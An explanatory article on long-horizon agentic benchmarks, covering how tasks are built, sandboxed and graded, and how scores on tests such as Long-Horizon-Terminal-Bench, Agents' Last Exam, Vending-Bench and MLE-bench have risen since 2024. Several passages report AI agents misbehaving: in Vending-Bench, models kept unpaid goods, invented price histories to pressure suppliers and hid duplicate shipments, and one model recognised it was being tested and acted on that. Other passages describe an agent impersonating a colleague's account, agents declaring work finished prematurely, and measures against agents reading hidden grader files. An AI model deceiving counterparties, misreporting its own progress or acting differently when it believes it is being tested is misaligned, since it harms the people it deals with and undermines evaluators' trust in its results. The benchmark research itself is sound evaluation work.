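# Long-horizon agentic benchmarks: why scores on multi-step tasks rise slowly, and how fast they have improved since 2024

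## What is a long-horizon agentic benchmark?

A long-horizon agentic benchmark tests how well an AI system can finish long tasks without help. Its designers write a set of tasks that each take many dependent steps, let the system work on each one for minutes, hours or days, and grade the result. The tasks range from repairing broken software to running a simulated vending business. The systems tested are nearly always large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text.

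A language model on its own turns one input into one output. Engineers turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop. The model issues a command, receives the result and generates the next command based on that result, until it finishes or runs out of time. The software that runs this loop is called the *harness*, or sometimes the scaffold. It provides tools, carries out the model's calls to them, and controls how much of the record so far is included in the model's input.

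Most older tests of language models ask separate questions and compare each answer with a key, so a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. In an agentic task, a mistake at one step changes the situation the model faces afterward, and it may keep causing damage long after the model has stopped mentioning it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agentic systems, is named after the resulting discrepancy. Models that solve research-grade reasoning problems in a single pass will lose track of an earlier decision during a job of several hours, or declare the work done when half of it is missing.

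### One task from instruction to grade

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task called the Alien Genetics Laboratory. An invented organism carries three copies of every gene instead of the usual two, and the agent has to work out the rules by which the organism inherits body size, colour and shell shape. Its eight tools let it cross two organisms, look up the offspring, check how much of its budget of experiments remains, discard organisms, run Python code, write a note, reread its notes and submit a final account, which it can do only once. Its instructions are to call one tool at a time, to state a thought and a plan before each call, and to keep notes.

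The paper reproduces part of an attempt by DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model enters a command to cross organism 54, which is blue, with organism 56, which is white, and produce ten offspring. The harness runs the cross in the simulation and returns the result, ten living offspring from 24 attempts at fertilisation. A *step* is one action together with its observed result. In the next step, the model writes a note about the outcome, and in the one after that it looks up the ten offspring, from which it picks another blue organism and another white one to cross. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, from the first instruction until the final submission or until the budget runs out.

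This run fails in a way that a single-answer test could not show. The model takes the mixture of blue and white young as confirmation of "incomplete dominance or co-dominance". The hidden rule is ordinary dominance, red over blue over white, and a blue parent with a white gene could also produce that mixture. The model never sets up a cross to tell the two explanations apart. Each step looks sensible on its own, but the model spends dozens of them repeating the same cycle of making a cross, writing a nearly identical note and looking up the offspring.

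At the end of the run, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, grades the submitted account against ten criteria worth 100 marks in total. Recognising the three gene copies earns 15 marks, giving approximate values for the three size genes earns 20, and the two criteria on colour earn 5 each. A vague or incomplete description of any item earns no marks, so a run that ended with the colour note above would get none of the ten marks for colour.

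Other benchmarks, such as *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), grade the files an agent produces. *AgencyBench* has agents build a web page on which two people can play Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row. The agent gets five tasks of rising difficulty: draw the board, let the players take turns, detect a win and replay the game, save and restore matches, and add a panel of diagnostics. Each task builds on the files from the one before, and the criteria for later tasks include a check that earlier features still work. A script opens the page on an isolated computer, clicks on the board and records the screen. It checks, for example, that the board's width is within 4 pixels of 640 and that the page blocks a second stone on an occupied point. Language models then score the code and the recorded images. If the score is below 60%, another model, standing in for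 the user, sends back the failed criteria and the agent tries again. The agent therefore works without people, but with much more guidance than the one in the genetics laboratory.

A score on such a test reflects both the model and the harness it runs in. On ten of AgencyBench's 32 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 50.8% in the harness that Li and colleagues wrote and 71.3% in Anthropic's own. GPT-5.2 gained only about one percentage point from switching to its developer's harness. The harness's effect can therefore be large, and it may differ between models in a ranking.

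### Three meanings of "long"

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, so the obvious way to measure it is to count steps. Luo and colleagues report that runs in the heaviest setting of the UltraHorizon benchmark average more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In their detailed figures, however, only the genetics laboratory passed 400 calls, with an average of 433, while the other two environments stayed below 265. Runs in the standard setting average a little over 60 calls, well above the fewer than 30 that Luo and colleagues give for typical earlier benchmarks.

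What counts as a step varies from test to test. UltraHorizon's step limit doesn't count note-taking or Python use, so Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 69 tool calls in the genetics laboratory under a 25-step limit. For τ-bench, an older test built around conversations with simulated customers, Luo and colleagues give 8 tool calls, while *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) takes 20 steps as representative.

A more serious difficulty is that the number of steps depends partly on the model. In a terminal, where an agent types commands to a computer, one step may contain a single command or a whole script. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) told agents in advance how many steps they had, and looked for the smallest limit under which a model still passed each task. Of the machine-generated tasks that models solved, 94% needed three steps or fewer. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* therefore separates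 a task's *work*, the number of operations it requires, from its *depth*, the number of steps that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of each before choosing the next. A task can require many operations but have little depth if the agent can choose most of them without seeing the results of earlier ones.

Mistakes lengthen runs too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. It describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 steps reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and its only effects outside the agent were the changed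 account name and one misdirected message.

**Tokens.** The subtitle of *AgencyBench* refers to million-token contexts, and Li and colleagues report that the average scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. Their measurements for individual models are somewhat higher, from 1.2 to 4.1 million. These figures count all the tokens used over a scenario, not the text a model must hold in context at once. A harness usually resends the record of the run at each step, so the model processes the early messages many times. GPT-5.2 used 3.4 million tokens in 89 rounds of tool calls, or roughly 38,000 per round. High token use doesn't necessarily mean hard decisions. Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, where runs exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple.

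The third measure is **human time**, which is how long a skilled person takes, or would take, to do the same task. The agent's own running time is a poor substitute because it depends on how fast the model responds. In AgencyBench, GLM-4.6 went through 105 rounds in 0.6 hours, while a Qwen model took 1.4 hours over 21 rounds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, grades its tasks by human time and uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the human time of tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed such data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The strongest models have reached estimates above 16 hours, about two working days, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves those models out of its trend line, following METR's own rule. It also warns that a 16-hour horizon,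 which describes tasks that would take a person 16 hours, is often misread as meaning that the agent can work unattended for that long.

A task's length in human time stays the same whether a model batches its commands or wastes fifty steps. However, someone has to find skilled people and time them, or else estimate how long they would take.

### Horizon, context and memory

A long task is different from a long context, although the two are easily confused. Chen and colleagues stress that a task's horizon, a model's context length and a system's memory can vary independently. *Context length* is the number of tokens a model can take in at one time. *Memory* is the whole system's ability to keep information from an earlier step or session available later. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's preferences between short chats has memory but may never face a long task, and a model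 with a very long context may start every session with no information from earlier ones.

The genetics laboratory separates horizon, context and memory fairly well. The experimenters capped the context at 128,000 tokens, but the longest runs averaged over 208,000, so their full record could not fit into the model's input. In one version, whenever the history approached the limit, the harness cleared everything except the basic instructions and told the model to consult its own notes. In that version, the horizon was 433 tool calls, the context was 128,000 tokens, and the memory was the model's notes. A failure under these conditions might come from bad reasoning about genes or from a bad note, and the final score alone does not show which.

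### What the scores are for

The simplest score is the *pass rate*, the share of tasks or runs that meet the benchmark's bar for success. *Partial credit* rewards the part of a task that the agent completed, even if it didn't finish. The choice matters a great deal for long tasks, because there are many ways to do most of the work and still fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 30 tasks. The average score was 0.221 when only complete success counted and 0.653 with partial credit.

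A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer be used to rank them reliably. If every leading model passes 97 or 98 tasks out of 100, the ranking depends on one or two tasks, and researchers write a harder test. This is one reason benchmarks have been getting longer.

Developers use these benchmarks to compare models and to check whether a new training method has worked. *T1* (2026), for instance, presents an agent trained for long terminal tasks and reports its results on three suites it was not trained on. Evaluators outside the companies instead want to judge how much work a system could do unsupervised, and in which fields. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on publicly available models as part of assessing whether AI could speed up AI research.

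The title of that METR post, from November 2026, is hard to reconcile with the low scores on new long tests. When UltraHorizon appeared in September 2025, the best model averaged 14.33 marks out of 100, and 33 human participants averaged only 26.52. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published 105 new terminal tasks, and none of the six current models they tried passed half of them. METR's original measurements showed faster progress than these scores alone might suggest, with the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. At that pace, the length would have increased elevenfold in the fourteen months between the two papers.

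## How are the tasks built, run and graded?

New long-horizon benchmarks start with low scores partly because their builders look for tasks that current models fail. For *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) drafted 120 terminal tasks, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them repeatedly with an hour and a half per attempt, and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. They kept 46. The 403 tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most of which are used to train agents, were also meant to be too hard for strong models to complete reliably. A first score of 10% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that agents can do 10% of the work in a field, because the builders screened out much of what agents already did well.

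### Where the tasks come from

Most tasks in the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench start from a realistic engineering or data problem. The builders write a complete project that solves it, then deliberately break the project. In one task, the agent has to repair a faulty program for measuring heatwaves, rainfall and drought in climate data. Other tasks involve rewriting three Python libraries from bare outlines, reproducing a published experiment, or playing chess against a superhuman engine, where the score depends on how long the agent survives.

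The builders also supply a reference solution for each task, which must earn full marks from the grader. This proves the task is possible, but not that the instructions contain everything a newcomer needs. For version 2.0, the team had DeepSeek-V4-Pro compare each task's instructions with its grader to find missing information.

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues generated 30 of the new tasks in version 2.0 from existing scientific software. They take a working program, such as a simulator of how sound behaves in a room, and run it under many settings. The agent sees six of the resulting examples and must write a program that behaves the same way in three other cases it never sees. The original program supplies the correct answers.

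*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from past projects uploaded by more than 250 working specialists, who had spent days or weeks on them. The tasks cover 55 fields, which the team derived from the US government's list of occupations by keeping only jobs done mainly on a computer. A reviewer screens each proposal, an engineer turns it into a runnable test and tries it out, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer. When the paper appeared, the collection held 1,490 task instances, 323 of which had not yet passed the final check. An instance is one set of inputs with its expected output, and several can share a procedure and a grader. One machining workflow accounts for 18 instances, so the collection has fewer distinct workflows than instances.

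Sun and colleagues accept a task only if a program or a few observable criteria can determine whether the result is correct. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" would not qualify, but a request to reproduce a particular existing game would, because a script can compare the map, characters and course of events with the original. The rule makes grading more dependable but excludes work whose quality is a matter of taste.

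Li and colleagues cite HCAST and RE-Bench as examples of suites calibrated to human time, whose designers compared agents with people on the same kind of work. Sun and colleagues rely on their contributors' past projects and give a range of hours to weeks for the whole suite, which is too coarse to place any single task at, say, twelve hours.

For their own tasks, Li and colleagues report only the resources that agents used, which averaged 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes per run in version 1. The average time falls to about 83 minutes without one odd entry, a model called Hy3 that is listed at 176 minutes per task despite a nominal limit of 90.

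### Sandboxes, limits and repeated runs

An agent that can run any command needs an isolated environment, called a *sandbox*, so that it can't damage anything outside or find the answers. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses a container, a sealed software environment with the files and tools for one task. Agents' Last Exam uses whole virtual machines running Windows or Linux, because many of its tasks need graphical programs. Each machine has four folders. The agent reads the task's files from the first, finds the installed software in the second, and can write only to the third. The fourth, which the agent can't see, holds the expert's reference answers.

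Some sandboxes also change while the agent works. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes ClawMark, a benchmark that imitates jobs lasting several days. The online services the agent uses change between its turns, and a program checks their state afterward.

Hiding the answers from the agent is harder when the grader runs more than once. In version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the grader checks the agent's work every 30 minutes, and Li and colleagues warn that hidden grading data can leak from one phase of a run into the next. They separated the grader from the agent's processes, deleted its logs before the agent resumed, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had accessed the hidden files.

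The effect of time limits varies widely between benchmarks. Agents' Last Exam allows five hours, and only 3.8% of runs reach that limit. Version 1 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench allowed 90 minutes, and about four in five failed runs were still in progress when time ran out, so scores depended on speed as well as skill.

The three-hour runs of version 2.0 show how much speed can matter. Hunyuan hy4, a model from Tencent, took 141 seconds per step, against 23 seconds for MiniMax M3. When hy4 solved a task, it typically needed only 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but it got through fewer than 80 steps in the whole three hours. It came fourth under this limit and would have come ninth if the runs had stopped after one hour. GPT-6 Astra would hardly have noticed the difference, since it finished 34 of its 36 solved tasks within the first hour. (This count uses the half-hourly checks and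 differs by one task from the final ranking.)

Li and colleagues estimate that one pass through the 77 tasks of version 2.0 costs about $285 with hy4 and about $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, or $397 per task. They used list prices and ignored discounts for resending the same text, so actual costs may be lower. Sun and colleagues put the cost of an average run on Agents' Last Exam at $3 to $10 for a leading agent.

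These costs explain why evaluators often run each task only once. The results in version 1 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench come from 782 runs, one for each of 17 models on each of 46 tasks. Sun and colleagues repeated some of their runs three times, and the average scores usually varied by one to three percentage points. With several runs per task, evaluators can report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of *k* separate runs. A single run per task gives only pass@1, which doesn't show whether an agent always solves a task or got lucky.

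The small number of tasks also makes the scores uncertain. The best model in version 1 passed 13 of 46, or 28.3%. If we treat those tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.283 × 0.717 / 46), or about 6.6 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side gives a range of about 15% to 41%. The tasks are not a random sample, so this range is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a gap of two or three tasks between models is weak evidence that one is better.

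### Passing and partial credit

An all-or-nothing grader runs a set of tests on the finished work and records a pass only if every test succeeds. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench instead divides each task into subtasks and gives each one a score *r* between 0 and 1. Some subtasks are simply right or wrong, such as whether a service responds to requests. Others earn a fraction, for example when a reproduced measurement is close to the published one. The task's reward, *R*, is the weighted average:

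*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

The weights *w* are equal unless the builders give the final goal more weight. Li and colleagues usually count a task as passed if *R* is at least 0.95, and also report how many tasks reach 1.0.

Suppose an agent has to repair a data pipeline with ten equally weighted subtasks. It gets nine right but writes the last file in a format that no other program can read. The run's reward is 0.90, which counts as 90% under partial credit but as zero under the pass rule, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

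If the best agent a year earlier completed only two of the ten subtasks, partial credit has risen from 20% to 90% while the pass rate hasn't changed. Completing one more subtask would turn the failure into a pass. A pass rate can therefore stay flat through a long period of improvement and then climb quickly, if agents come close to passing many tasks at the same time.

Of the 782 runs in Version 1, only 50 passed, while 90 were near-misses with a reward between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but reached 0.94 on one. Another 241 runs earned less than 0.05, so near-misses account for only part of the low score.

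Partial credit has the opposite weakness. A pipeline with nine of its ten parts working may score 90% and still be useless to its owner if the tenth is the file she needed. The score also depends on how the builders divided the task. If subtasks are either right or wrong and carry equal weight, a pass mark of 0.95 allows no mistakes among ten subtasks but one among twenty. To limit easy credit, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives little weight to the checks an agent can see, which cover only file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the reward depends on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, which an agent can't pass by memorising the visible ones.

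The version 1 paper first came out in July 2026. The version 1 figures in this table come from its October 14, 2026 revision, which has the same date as the version 2.0 paper.

| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 77 |
| Domains | 9 | 13 |
| Time limit | 90 minutes | 3 hours |
| Models | 17 | 15 |
| Average tokens per run | 9.8 million | 27.3 million |
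| Average cost per run | $10.79 | $48.41 |
| Best model, reward of 0.95 or more | Grok 4.5, 13 tasks (28.3%) | GPT-6 Astra, 37 tasks (48.1%) |
| Best model, full reward | 19.6% of tasks | 42.9% of tasks |
| Share of all runs at 0.95 or more | 6.4% | 16.8% |

The test changed along with the models, so the difference between the two columns does not measure progress alone. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of the 46 tasks (15%) in version 1, and 14 of 47 (30%) in the part of version 2.0 that contains the same 46 tasks and one more.

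The longer time limit can't explain most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a reward of 0.53 on those tasks after one hour in version 2.0, while no model in version 1 averaged more than 0.51 by the end of its run. Between the versions, Li and colleagues repaired faulty tasks and parts of the grading software. They also changed the harness to check an agent's claim that it has finished. If the work falls short, the run continues and the agent learns that something is still wrong. In version 1, such a claim could end the run too early. The papers don't separate the effects of these changes.

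The new tasks also favour the leader, GPT-6 Astra. It passed 24 of the 30 tasks generated from scientific software (80%) but only 13 of the other 47 (28%), of which GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14. If the builders had generated 60 tasks instead of 30 and GPT-6 Astra had done equally well on them, its overall score would have been about 57% instead of 48.1%.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam grades spreadsheets, 3D models, legal filings and video clips, so Sun and colleagues let each task's author choose from several ways of comparing the agent's work with the reference. A script may check for an exact value, accept a number within a set tolerance, or measure the distance between two surfaces.

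The most common arrangement is a pass/fail check, or gate, followed by a score. In a machining task, for example, the grader first checks whether the cutting tool collides with anything. If it does, the task scores zero. If it doesn't, the grader measures how closely the finished part matches the reference. The gate prevents an agent from earning partial credit for a result that would wreck the machine. However, it also makes scores harder to interpret, because a zero may mean that the agent got nowhere or that it made one disqualifying mistake in otherwise good work.

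The best configuration in the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. On the hardest group of 38 tasks, it passed none and averaged a score of 11.2%. In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard page from one of the benchmark's funders, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. The two results come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

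The order of some models on the leaderboard also depends on the kind of grade. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of tasks and averaged 48.4%, while GLM 5.3 passed 26.2% but averaged 54.4%. Somebody who needs finished work would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM 5.3 might suit somebody who plans to correct the agent's drafts.

To prevent *contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of their tasks and kept the rest private. About every six months, some private tasks become public and replace older ones. This rotation makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but scores from before and after a change are not directly comparable. Snorkel AI plans to score the official leaderboard on private tasks, but the November results come from 122 public ones, whose descriptions anyone can read.

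### Rubrics, ranks and money

A script can't easily judge whether a report is well argued or a video clip looks right, so graders use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with marks attached. They often have a language model apply it, as Luo and colleagues did in the genetics laboratory. Sun and colleagues reject tasks that could be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks correct. For the minority of tasks that do need a model's judgement, they ask the model narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and a program adds up the answers. WildClaw-Bench combines fixed rules, an inspection of the state in which the agent left the computer, and a model's judgement, according to *Continual Learning Exam*. A rubric total can hide the judge's errors, and it gives no credit for good ideas that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

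When people have already competed on a task, graders can rank the agent's result against theirs. The rank depends on who entered and how hard they tried, and it doesn't show how far the agent's result was from those just above and below it.

The last kind of grade is a quantity with no fixed maximum, such as money earned. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, and trades for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 table with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs.

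A balance in dollars has no fixed maximum, unlike a percentage score, but readers need something to compare it with. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which describes a strategy rather than the results of people who took the test.

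Averages also hide how much runs differ. Backlund and Petersson found that every model had some runs that went badly off course. In the September table, Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the stated spreads are ±$2,094 and ±$1,181, so their order may well be due to chance.

The balance also doesn't show why an agent earned what it did. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in November by the Chinese outlet 新智元, relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth. The model had recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. A low balance could reflect that suspicion or bad trading.

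A high balance can also be misleading, because the benchmark's score counts money from dishonest deals the same as money from honest ones. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra, and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

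## How often do agents beat the median human?

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions, and the best agent beat the median human entrant in 29.4% of its attempts. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes a system that did so in 84.0% of the same competitions. The newer system had twice as much time and made only one attempt at each competition, but the gap is too wide to be explained by luck. It is harder to judge how the 84% relates to human skill, because the human entrants used older tools and worked for an unknown number of hours.

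### What the rate measures

*MLEvolve* (2026), a paper on an agent for machine-learning competitions, defines the *above-median rate* as the share of tasks on which an agent's result beats half of the human competitors. An agent that beats the median in 30 of 75 competitions has a rate of 40%, whether it came first in those 30 or finished barely above the median.

Test designers choose the threshold for a pass rate, such as a reward of 0.95 on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, whereas the threshold for an above-median rate is the median entrant's score. An agent can therefore beat the median with a model too inaccurate to use if most entrants did badly, or fall short with a useful model if most did well.

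A *medal rate* also compares the agent with people, but the bar is higher than the median. Kaggle, the website that hosted the MLE-bench competitions, awards bronze, silver and gold medals by rank, with cut-offs that depend on how many teams enter. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams and to the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. Every medal therefore implies a result above the median, but the gap between the bronze cut-off and the median varies a lot. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the number of teams in several of the competitions. One on recognising birds from recordings had 81 teams, so the last bronze was at about 32nd place and the median was 41st. Another on spotting icebergs had 3,330 teams, so the last bronze was at 333rd place and the median was near 1,665th.

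Both rates reduce each ranking to a yes or a no. The *beat ratio*, which *MLEvolve* also defines, keeps more information because it averages the share of human competitors that the agent outperforms. An agent that finished ahead of 45% of the entrants in every competition would have a beat ratio of 45% and an above-median rate of zero.

The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. In *MLE-World* (2026), one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%), but its average percentile among human entrants was 10.4 points lower. The same paper describes an image competition in which 150 teams tied on a perfect score of 1. A submission that scored 0.99996 ranked at the 87.7th percentile and won no medal.

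### MLE-bench in 2024

A Kaggle competition gives entrants a dataset and something to predict, such as how quickly an mRNA vaccine degrades, and ranks them by the accuracy of their predictions on data whose answers they can't see. To build MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started with 5,673 finished competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. They classed 22 as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time needed to train the model. Another 38 were medium, at two to ten hours, and 15 were high, at more than ten. The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark.

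Each agent had up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most models. The team ran each agent at least three times on every competition. Agents could use a server to check the format of their prediction file, but not its score. The rules barred them from looking up solutions online and from filling in predictions from their own knowledge instead of building a model to make them.

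The team compared three harnesses. AIDE, designed for Kaggle competitions, keeps a branching record of candidate solutions and repeatedly prompts the model to improve on them. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose.

| Model | Harness | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
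| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

One reason for the low rates is that many runs produced nothing to grade. About 45% of GPT-4o's runs in AIDE ended without a valid file, and Chan and colleagues found that agents often skipped the format check although their instructions encouraged them to use it. But even among valid submissions, o1-preview beat the median only about 36% of the time and GPT-4o in AIDE about 26%, so the best agent of 2024 would probably have lost to the median team more often than it won even if all its files had been valid.

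The agents also used their time badly. In OpenHands and MLAB, runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions were to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model until the time ran out or it had made 500 attempts. This may largely explain why GPT-4o beat the median twice as often in AIDE as in OpenHands, even though its share of valid files was similar in both. Other runs failed because a command overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and the models rarely allowed for how long their code would take to run.

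Agents rarely recovered from a bad start by revising their work. They did well where a familiar method was enough, but struggled to find and recover from their own errors. In a longer trial, GPT-4o won many of its medals within the first couple of hours and the others more slowly. AIDE sometimes lost a medal by replacing a good solution with a worse one.

### The full set in 2026

The models with these weaknesses are now two years old. *Pro² Agent* reports valid submissions in all 75 competitions, results above the median in 63 of them (84.0%) and medals in 57 (76.0%). The agent beat the median without earning a medal in only six competitions. In 2024, more than 40% of o1-preview's above-median results earned no medal, so the newer system beats the median more often and tends to beat it by more.

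The figures come from a single 48-hour run per competition, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 70.2% of the 75 competitions, averaged over three 24-hour runs, with a standard error of 1.18 points. This implies that the result of one run through the full set typically varies by about two points (1.18 × √3). If Pro² Agent is roughly as consistent, chance could explain very little of the rise since 2024, but it might explain a good part of the system's 5.3-point lead over its nearest rival.

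OpenAI's official *MLE-bench* leaderboard lists only medal rates, so it can't be used to check the above-median figure. On April 15, 2026, Disarray was first with 77.8%, followed by LoongFlow with 62.7%. Both are marked for known leakage, meaning their developers acknowledged using test answers exposed in some of the competition files. The best systems without that mark, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, had 61.3%. OpenAI has asked developers to keep counting the faulty competitions until it releases a corrected version, so the scores of unmarked systems include them too.

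### Lite and smaller subsets

Some papers report higher above-median rates, but on easier or smaller sets. In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) tested an agent called HASTE on the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite. It beat the median in 19 of them (86.4%) and won medals in 17. HASTE writes down short lessons after each competition and loads the relevant ones when it starts another.

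That score combines two rounds. HASTE won medals in nine competitions (40.9%) in the first round. Kim and colleagues then reran only the other 13, this time with the lessons HASTE had accumulated, and it won medals in eight of them. The lessons may well have helped, but a second try can also succeed by chance, and the nine competitions where HASTE had already won medals were not rerun.

A side experiment with eight of the competitions suggests that chance mattered. When Kim and colleagues ran HASTE without any lessons, it won gold in a contest to detect eye disease, which it had failed in the first round, but won nothing in one to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, where it had taken silver. These runs allowed fewer revisions than the main ones, so the comparison isn't perfect.

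Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, report that their agent beat the median human in all seven Lite competitions they tested, with one run on each. They sorted the 22 Lite competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals, then sampled two easy ones, two medium and three hard. Two older agents, Famou-Agent and CAIR MARS+, also beat the median in all seven if we take the best of their reported results, so the perfect score doesn't distinguish EurekAgent from them.

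EurekAgent was also tested under more lenient conditions than agents were in 2024. Xin and colleagues report that it can search the web for existing open-source solutions, which the original rules forbid. It can also submit candidates to a hidden grader and receive official scores during the run, whereas the MLE-bench server reveals only whether the format is right. An agent that sees its test scores can keep whichever version happens to do best on the test.

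HASTE's 86.4% is not directly comparable with Pro² Agent's 84.0%, because HASTE faced only the 22 easiest competitions, known as Lite. Medal rates can fall sharply as difficulty rises. On OpenAI's leaderboard, MLEvolve won medals in 80.3% of the low-complexity competitions, 57.9% of the medium ones and 42.2% of the high ones. Agents with the same Lite score can also differ widely on the full set. Three agents on the leaderboard (R&D-Agent with GPT-5, MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 and Leeroo) all have a medal rate of 68.2% on Lite, but 35.1%, 44.0% and 50.7% on all 75 competitions. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.967 between Lite and full-set results, so Lite is useful for a rough ordering of systems but much less useful for estimating any one system's score on the harder tasks.

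Each result also counts for more in a smaller set. One competition is worth 1.3 percentage points on the full set, 4.5 on Lite and 14.3 on Xin and colleagues' set of seven. The choice of harness matters here too, as it did on AgencyBench, according to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Whether an agent seems to beat the median human can depend on which competitions are chosen. Weco AI, which introduced AIDE, claimed that the agent beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle contests the company selected itself. Chan and colleagues estimated that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median in only about 10% of the competitions they selected.

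### Who is the median human?

The "median human" in MLE-bench is the middle team on an old Kaggle leaderboard. The competitions that *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* lists had between 50 and 3,330 teams. Entrants often had weeks or months, but a leaderboard shows only where each team finished. A team that made one submission after an evening's work counts as much as one that worked every weekend for three months. The above-median rate therefore doesn't measure how many hours of skilled work an agent replaces.

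Agents also have tools that many of the entrants lacked. One contest, on detecting insults in online comments, used a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the comments. The gold medal threshold was 0.833, the score of the fifth-best of 50 teams. HASTE scored 0.953 after finding that its best starting point was DeBERTa-v3, a ready-made language model that didn't exist when those teams competed. DeBERTa-v3 probably accounts for much of HASTE's lead over the human teams, and an engineer entering today could download it too.

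On some leaderboards, the median and top scores are so close that rank means little. OpenAI lists three such competitions, all in Lite. In one, a May 2022 contest with 1,152 teams, the gold threshold was 0.9982, and HASTE scored 0.9963 but won no medal. A slightly different sample of test data could move an agent past hundreds of teams on a leaderboard like that.

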